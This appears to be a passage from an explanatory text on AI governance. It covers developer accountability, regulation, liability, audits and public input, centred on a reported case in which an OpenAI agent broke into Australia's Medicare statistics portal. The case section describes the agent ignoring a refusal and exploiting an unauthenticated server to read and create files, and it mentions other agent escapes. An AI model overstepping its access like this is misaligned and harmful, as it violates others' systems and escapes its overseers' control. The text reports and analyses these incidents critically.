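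A minister put the Robodebt scheme to cabinet, but an official had misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the proposal. The commission recommended making departments attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law, and the government has since reformed the budget process. A minister who approves AI for benefit claims should similarly have to see the vendor's test results and any objections from front-line staff, and parliament should be able to ask for both.

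Even a well-informed parliament may accept a harsh system if few voters claim the benefit, and some taxpayers may like the savings. Courts can protect the tenant from an unlawful rule or from discrimination, but not from every harsh rule. To change a rule that is harsh but lawful, she would have to persuade other voters, and an honest explanation of how it works would at least give her something to show them.

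## How governments and courts hold AI developers to account

A minister who approves faulty benefits software has to explain herself to parliament. The company that trained the underlying model is outside the chain of delegation, so a regulator, court or parliamentary committee needs other means of holding it to account: information about what it did, the power to question the people responsible, and the power to impose consequences. In 2026 the Australian government had to deal with a developer when the government had only some of these means.

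### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent found that the portal's server would run instructions sent without a password through its public reporting page. It used this to read parts of internal program files, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI said it had not intended any of this and had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

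| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in some reports) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the breach from the prime minister | 97 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 109 |

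OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then waited about four weeks before emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia opened the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The weakness stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI learned of it.

Australia had no law that made AI developers report such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

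Parliament used its power to ask questions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon. Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He promised that it would now give notice even with partial information. The committee got a public explanation and a commitment that others could check later, but it had to accept the witness OpenAI chose.

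Australia also had criminal laws against unauthorised access to data, but nobody used them against OpenAI, which suffered bad publicity but no legal penalty. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

The government was not entirely open with voters either. While officials were still investigating, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. A short silence can be sensible while engineers repair a system, but the public learned about this message only in November, when the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence at a senator's request. The government has published the 18 recommendations of its rapid review, but not the findings behind them.

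Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 with a dedicated AI safety regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the duties the government is considering for developers, including rapid notice of incidents, independent evaluation of models, and published safety frameworks.

### Rules, inquiries and promises

Other governments have moved earlier or chosen different tools. The table compares their main instruments with Australia's plan.

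| Instrument | Applies to | Information owed, and to whom | Maximum sanction | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers of these models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Technical documents and serious incidents to regulators; a summary of training content to the public | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; loss of market access | Information requests, no reported fine |
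| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework to the public; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | Whatever the commission demands | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Open, no reported outcome |
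| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Promises of internal controls and an outside auditor | None in law | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges | Access for outside evaluators | None in law | Voluntary |
| Australia's planned law | AI developers | Incidents and safety frameworks, among other things | Not yet set | Bill due in 2027 |

The EU has the broadest powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. American powers are more scattered. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the FTC's inquiry on 30 September. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which gives it the first two powers, but it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

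President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it. He had said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer can ask questions and embarrass a company that breaks its commitments, but the accord provides no further penalty.

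### What developers must reveal

What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. One kind of critical safety incident is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so developers might not have to report a similar breach in California.

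The Australian review recommends considering a wider reporting duty that would include "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions the developer didn't intend. That would cover the Medicare breach, but taken literally it would also cover an agent that deletes the wrong file on its own test machine. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so a regulator that asked for reports of every such action could soon have too much to read. A practical rule might require a report within days whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, and a periodic summary of lesser failures.

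Under a reporting duty, the developer writes its own account, which audits are meant to test. Illinois has adopted annual audits of developers, and California passed auditing laws in 2026. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its safety procedures, but it would be a slow way to learn about a security flaw in a government website. Reporting and audits work better together, because an auditor can compare the incidents in a developer's internal records with the ones it reported.

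Outside evaluators working inside the companies could see still more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. An evaluator with daily access to internal records might have seen the Medicare entry in August and asked why nobody had contacted the Australian government. But she would only help that government if her contract let her tell it and the company couldn't remove her for doing so.

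Employees can also tell regulators about problems that a company left out of its records. The EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work at AI companies, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that investigators may interview staff.

### How the EU has used its power to question

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

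Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before announcing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The AI Office can enforce these requests by law, which it could not do with a voluntary promise. A company that ignores a request about its models, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

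Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any such case will raise the question of whether the AI Act applied at all, because the agents attacked other organisations during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test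 environment and affects the EU market.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to let researchers experiment without a regulator present, because an experiment on somebody else's server is no longer internal. But the companies could reply that duties under the Act depend on putting a model on the market, and that an escape doesn't count as doing so. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents are evidence that a company failed to assess risks properly. If the courts reject both arguments, an EU agency in Services Australia's position could have no remedy under these rules against a developer whose unreleased agent broke into its systems.

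### Consequences large enough to matter

A maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover grows with the company, so a developer with annual sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. In New York, the same developer would pay at most $1 million for a first violation.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose that reporting a breach would cost a company €5 million in repairs, legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent, outsiders have a 2 per cent chance of finding out. On financial grounds alone, the company will report only if the fine F satisfies:

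0.02 × F > €5 million, so F > €250 million

If auditors and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, any fine above €25 million is enough. These figures are invented, and reputation and conscience also influence companies. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach though it had no legal duty to. But Kwon admitted that the breach might have stayed hidden, which suggests that the chance of discovery can be very low. In that case, better detection does more good than a higher maximum fine.

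Governments can also make reporting less legally risky for companies. The Australian review suggests exploring protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. But a company could then report a serious failure simply to make the evidence unusable against it. Parliament could avoid this by barring the use of prompt reports as evidence while leaving investigators free to prove the same facts from other records.

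Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, doubts that fines can be large enough for such wealthy companies and wants the people in charge to face criminal liability. Andrew Kay of the security firm Illumio, however, argues in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that the threat of prosecution has prevented few breaches so far. His point applies best to hackers whom police can't find. The threat could affect a developer more, because it has a known address, a board and investors.

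### Fault for an act nobody ordered

Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explains in the same article that offences of unauthorised access require intention or knowledge, so a prosecutor who charged OpenAI over its agent's access to the Medicare portal would have to prove one of them. Because an agent has no legal personality, it can't have either in law. The prosecutor would have to attribute the intention or knowledge to the company, which Hattie thinks would be very difficult if the agent acted in ways that its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

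This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but the gap narrows when we consider what people did before and after the agent acted. Someone gave internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. Walsh says disconnecting it would have prevented the break-in. Dana McKay, a computing researcher in Melbourne, adds that developers build these models to overcome obstacles. In their view, OpenAI was careless, even though it didn't intend the result.

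OpenAI's best defence is that the Medicare breach happened in June, before the Hugging Face attack in July. Press reports described the breach as possibly the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website. A court might therefore find that a reasonable developer could have missed the danger. This defence would be much weaker for a breach in October, when every developer knew what had happened over the summer. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI by then monitored training in real time and had warned the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Courts can judge its later conduct against those practices.

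The four weeks of silence are simpler to judge because they require no theory about the agent's intentions. People at OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, and they decided when and how to tell Services Australia, but no law made the delay an offence.

The Australian review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it paid a bribe, even if no one in charge knew, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

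Much would depend on who had to prove whether the developer took reasonable steps. If prosecutors had to show that it didn't, they would need test records and internal messages that only the developer has. If the developer had to show that it did, it could produce the evidence easily, but the state could convict it without proving carelessness. Putting the burden on the defendant would be hard to justify if an individual could go to prison, but easier if the defendant were a company that faced a fine and kept all the records. The offence would also need a rule for shared control, since a customer might remove a safeguard that the developer had installed.

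### Who must prove what in a liability claim

Fines go to the state and do not compensate people harmed by a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier for those people to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

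Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a tenant's flat. After an update it overheats the boiler, and a fire destroys her furniture. She has to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. She doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless or meant the boiler to overheat.

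She may still struggle to show what went wrong inside the software, so the directive helps her with evidence:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
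- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, its causal role, or both are likely. The court then presumes what she can't prove.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for learned models, whose developers often can't predict every failure. The defence doesn't help if the defect came from an update under the company's control and the company could have discovered it by then.

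The directive doesn't cover many of the harms relevant to this subject. Individuals can claim compensation under it only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of private data. A tenant who loses housing benefit because software misread her payslips has lost money but suffered none of these harms. Services Australia couldn't have used such a law either, because it is a public body and suffered no damage of this kind.

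In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people claim for other losses in fault-based cases under national law. A claimant would still have had to prove that the company breached a duty of care and that the AI's output caused the loss. The court could then have presumed that the company's fault led to the AI's output, which is the hardest link to prove. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*) that if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

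After the withdrawal, claimants can still bring ordinary negligence claims in national courts, but they face the harder burden of proof and rules that vary between countries. Courts elsewhere can apply laws that don't mention AI. Texas, for example, is suing OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't.

### When the regulator depends on the company

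Developers usually know far more about their models than the auditors who check them, and often choose and pay those auditors. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. The same problem affects financial and environmental audits, and there is good evidence that governments can reduce it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

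The experiment changed several things at once, and a chimney's emissions are easier to measure than a model's behaviour. There may also be too few qualified AI auditors to assign them at random. Still, a state could collect a fee from every developer and choose the auditors itself, which would at least remove the developer's power to dismiss them.

Officials' dependence on company expertise is harder to fix. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff for all the companies it oversees. In Australia, a ministerial briefing of 18 September said there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's email had listed the same three things in the same order. The agency may have reached this conclusion independently from its own logs, but it was still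 reviewing them that day.

Those logs may be part of the answer. A regulator can test a developer's review without repeating all of it by examining a random sample of runs, comparing them with records from the organisations that an agent visited, and questioning staff separately about any differences. It will still need people who understand the results. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them under its plan.

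Developers based abroad are harder to hold to account. Altman could decline an invitation to Sydney, and Australian police would need help from American authorities to gather evidence in California. Governments can attach conditions to market access, as the EU does, but the threat of a ban is less credible because a ban would also hurt the hospitals, firms and ministries that use the product. Regulators may also face political retaliation. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

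Some Australian agencies want American developers to train models in the country, which they think would give the government more access and influence. Local offices and data centres would put some of a developer's assets within reach of Australian courts, but the government could then lose that investment if it enforced the law strictly. Smaller countries might do better to act together, because a company can more easily ignore one regulator than ten that compare its answers. They could share incident reports and agree to require developers to notify all of them at once.

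### A single regulator

Britain has mostly left AI to existing regulators, each responsible for its own field, such as privacy, broadcasting or finance. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A government update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI.

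The Medicare case supports the committee's proposal in one respect. OpenAI wrote to the agency whose website its agent had entered, and that agency treated the email as a routine security tip. Nine days later, a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, and no one had. A single regulator would have given OpenAI an obvious place to report, and its staff would have understood why the fact that the agent ignored a refusal mattered more than which files it opened.

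A single regulator would know less about housing benefit than the bodies that already oversee it, and a model's risks depend heavily on how it is used. The EU divides the work for this reason, with the AI Office responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities for most other systems. Britain could likewise put one regulator in charge of developers and let existing bodies oversee how the models are used. The tenant could then complain to the ombudsman about her refused claim, and the ombudsman could ask the AI regulator to check whether the same model was misreading payslips elsewhere.

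## Who decides what AI is built and how it behaves

Companies currently decide which AI models to train, and they write the rules for what those models say and do. A regulator can investigate a model only after a company has decided to train it. Other institutions could take over these choices or share them. We can compare these institutions by how each would decide whether a company may train a model beyond a stated level of capability, such as recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can build better AI with little human involvement.

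### A limit that applies before training

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the decision has to rest on a forecast. A crude one uses the number of calculations that training will take:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on AI systems above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above that limit.

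Officials can check before training starts whether a model will exceed a limit on computation, but the amount of computation doesn't directly measure the model's ability. Developers keep learning to get more from the same amount, so a model trained below the limit in a few years may be more capable than one trained above it today.

A British bill instead defines the systems it would ban by what they can do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. These abilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure them in advance. A workable rule might use the amount of computation to decide which projects need scrutiny, and tests during training to decide whether they may continue.

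### How five institutions would decide

A company's managers would compare the planned model with their own safety policy, and its board could overrule them. Anthropic has tried to make its board less dependent on investors through a Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. They don't vote on training runs, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. The foundation can also dismiss them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.

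Legal powers like these may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Investors can also pressure a board. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to ot.gr's *Anthropic* (2026).

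A licensing agency would make the company apply for permission. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a committee of the British House of Commons has proposed a regulator with much of this power. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would apply the limit. A company refused permission could presumably go to court.

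With a public laboratory, the state would train the model itself, and a minister would answer to parliament for the decision. Switzerland's public universities released the language model Apertus in 2025, so public bodies can build such systems, though Apertus was far less capable than the leading commercial models. Owning a laboratory doesn't stop private companies from building more capable models. To stop them, the state would have to buy them out or ban them from training such models, and the power they had held would then pass to the state.

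A citizens' assembly would hear from developers, critics and people an AI model might affect, then recommend a limit. Its members could say what risk they would accept in return for better medicine, but they would need help to judge a company's test results. Austria's climate assembly met over six weekends, which is too slow for approving individual training runs. An assembly would be better suited to setting a limit in advance for an agency to apply.

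An international body would apply a limit that governments had agreed on, and would need inspectors or reports from members to detect violations. No such body exists. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check them; and AI serves good purposes. None of these aims yet specifies which models a company may not train.

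The speeds in this table are rough guesses.

| Decider | Who can remove it | Access to information | Expertise | Speed | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Trustees, a foundation or shareholders | Everything managers share | High | Days | None |
| Licensing agency | Ministers or parliament | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on its budget | Weeks or months | Those that want to sell in the country |
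| Public laboratory | The government, and voters through it | Full for its own models, little for others | Depends on whom it can hire | Days or weeks | None |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, but it disbands | What organisers and witnesses provide | Low at first | Months | None |
| International body | Member governments | Whatever members agree to open | Pooled from members | Years to create, then perhaps months | Developers in member countries |

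Of those who decide what AI is built and how it behaves, the one with the best information is also the hardest for the public to remove. A government agency could narrow the gap in information if it had enough money to hire people who understand the models. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

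### Companies without a mandate and voters without knowledge

Suppose that training a model would earn a company €10 billion and bring other people €5 billion in benefits, but carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs society €2,000 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, €200 billion. On average, its shareholders gain:

10 − 0.01 × 200 = €8 billion

Society as a whole loses:

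15 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −€5 billion

An honest and well-informed board acting for its shareholders would therefore go ahead. This is the strongest reason to take the decision away from companies, because it doesn't assume that anyone is greedy or careless. Directors with special duties could give weight to the other losses, but the people who bear those losses didn't choose the directors and can't dismiss them.

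If the true chance of an accident is instead 0.1 per cent, society gains €13 billion on average, and a legislature that stopped the training would have done harm. Opponents of public control have a point here, because voters and most legislators can't tell which estimate is right. A parliament that voted on each training run would often be guessing.

Technical knowledge helps with only part of the decision about what AI to build. An engineer may know more than a member of the public about the chance of an accident, but not about how many deaths a cure for a disease would be worth. Developers also disagree with each other. They told the Commons committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee found that each set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, argues that good collective decisions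 about AI also need value-based input from groups that promote the public interest.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, suggests giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, with experts working within those limits. The Commons committee instead gives the choice of acceptable risk to ministers, whom voters can remove. Either way, the public would depend on experts to estimate the risk, so it would need some experts who don't work for the applicant.

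### The Democracy Levels framework

Companies sometimes invite the public to help decide how AI behaves. The invitation may give people real power, or only a chance to comment. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for telling these apart, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. It measures how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the training question, the levels are:

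- **Level 0:** The company sets the limit alone.
- **Level 1:** An assembly recommends a limit, and the company uses the advice as it likes.
- **Level 2:** The assembly writes a limit ready for use. The company must apply it unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The assembly's limit is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the assembly's remit.
- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically, for example whenever a company plans a model above a certain size.
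- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies, with checks on one another, also decide when and how such processes take place.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. A higher level isn't always better, because binding a company to the conclusions of a badly informed or unrepresentative group could do harm. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge separately whether the process was good, whether the company could bind itself to the result, and whether the public knew about it and trusted it.

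They think the case for giving up power is strongest when third parties can't easily avoid a decision's effects and those effects are large enough to justify the process. Training a model that might escape human control fits this description far better than choosing a chatbot's default tone.

### Two exercises in public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The organisers chose participants to resemble the adult population. Through Polis, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, reworded the popular statements as principles and used them to train a research model. About half of the principles matched ideas in Anthropic's own list. The research model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and was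 about as good at language and mathematics.

Anthropic applied only one of the public's principles, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise arguably moved from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing, accepting or rejecting the participants' principles, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them.

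In OpenAI's collective alignment work, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked several possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, staff considered changes to the document, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others. This was also level 1. The immediate result was a revised document, which OpenAI would still have had to train its models to follow.

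| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What changed | Who had the final say | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Wrote principles and voted on them | A research model, and one principle in a released model | Anthropic | 1 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Parts of the Model Spec | OpenAI | 1 |
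| Meta's Oversight Board, rulings on single posts | Appointed members | Ruled on whether Meta should remove a post | The fate of that post | The board | 4 |

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at level 4 because they are binding, but note that the board was not designed to represent the public. Its advice on wider policy is only level 1 because Meta can ignore it.

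OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs programme had earlier funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of the teams and found several shared assumptions, including that participation should produce abstract principles for a single model and that people should agree on those principles. A tenant whose payslips the software has misread may have no opinion about abstract principles, but she could tell a developer a lot about payslips. Moats and Ganguly suggest that companies may not be the right organisers for such work.

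The companies also chose the subject of both exercises. They asked people how a model should behave, but not whether the company should train a more powerful one. The participants may well have improved the models' behaviour, but they had no say in that larger decision.

### Himmelreich's argument against "democratizing AI"

*Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of its title phrase: wider access to AI tools, wider involvement in developing them, a wider share of the profits, and control over how society governs AI. It gives priority to the last, since a democratic public might decide to restrict access to a dangerous model.

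In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five reasons for opposing one version of this idea, that more people should be directly involved in more decisions about AI.

Whether AI needs democratic legitimation depends on what it does. We demand democratic control of the state because it coerces us, affects most of our lives and organises our cooperation with each other. Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't need the same legitimation because, on its own, it does none of these things. This is right about a spelling checker. The argument is less convincing for software that decides housing benefit, which is part of a coercive system. It is wrong for a model that could harm people who never agreed to use it, because whoever imposes a serious risk on the public owes the public a justification, as with a nuclear reactor.

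**Participation duplicates existing institutions.** Parliaments, courts and agencies already govern technology, and a separate forum for AI could confuse people about who is in charge. *Power to the People?* (2022), which favours participation, also says that some matters belong to democratic institutions and laws. But existing institutions do little to govern how AI is trained. In Britain, regulators lack the power to test some systems before release or to block unacceptable ones, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). This gap supports Himmelreich's preference for stronger institutions as much as it supports participation.

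**One objection to participation is that it takes time and money, which leads to injustice.** If developers consult the public constantly, people with free evenings will have the most influence. *The urban right to AI* replies that cities already pay for consultations on roads and buildings, and could spend more on AI where the risks are greater. Paying 100 members of an assembly €150 each per day for 12 days would cost €180,000. Even if staff and experts cost ten times as much, the total would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The objection is a good reason not to consult people about everything, but it doesn't rule out paying a random sample to consider a few major decisions.

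**Participation is morally short-sighted.** Participants may overlook people who are not in the room. Americans who discuss a chatbot's manners may not think of the workers abroad who label its training data. This can happen in any assembly, but also in a ministry or a boardroom. Organisers can invite witnesses from groups that participants might forget, and courts can protect rights that a majority would ignore.

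Himmelreich rightly argues that participation is the wrong response to injustice. A tenant who has lost her benefit because of a biased system needs her money and a legal remedy, which an invitation to a workshop doesn't provide. But people may also want a say over a risk before it has harmed anyone, and that is a separate reason to involve the public.

Himmelreich concludes that governments should make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic. He would leave detailed technical choices to experts and keep broad standards under political control. That division is hard to draw, because a technical setting, such as the threshold at which benefits software refuses a claim, can also be a political choice. Still, his argument is compatible with a licensing agency that answers to ministers. It mainly counts against asking crowds to design models. Zimmermann,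 Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, warn against using such arguments to dismiss democratic control altogether.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

These arguments became practical in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer and people inside AI companies had begun warning the public. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Former employees told the Commons committee that commercial pressure, contracts and financial penalties could discourage staff from raising concerns.

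On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Companies can't simply agree to do this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) gives legal advice on reducing the legal risk. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would avoid the problem.

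Amodei proposed such a law in a second essay on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model, admit outside evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

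The wait matters most if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the next four generations of a model would take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, for a total of 225 days. A 60-day wait before each would raise the total to 465 days. It would also limit a company to about six generations a year, however fast development becomes. According to ot.gr, Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. A company could respond by making each generation a larger step, so the wait only works well alongside limits on capability.

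Anthropic also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It made this decision alone and could reverse it alone, which puts the decision at level 0 of the Democracy Levels framework. Its proposal for legislation would give some of that power to the government, though rules that match what Anthropic already does would burden it less than its rivals. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine the details.

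In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and the societies that govern them choose. He still opposes a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Casar replied that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The two disagree about whether anyone can build such a system safely, and about whether other countries would stop if America did. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's ideas had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

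President Trump had already rejected guardrails, writing in September that the only one AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Unlike Amodei, Trump had won an election, so he had a mandate to decide whether the government should regulate AI. But his refusal to do so left the decision about training with the companies, which had no mandate. His approach also relies on the president being wise, so it gives citizens little protection if the next one isn't.

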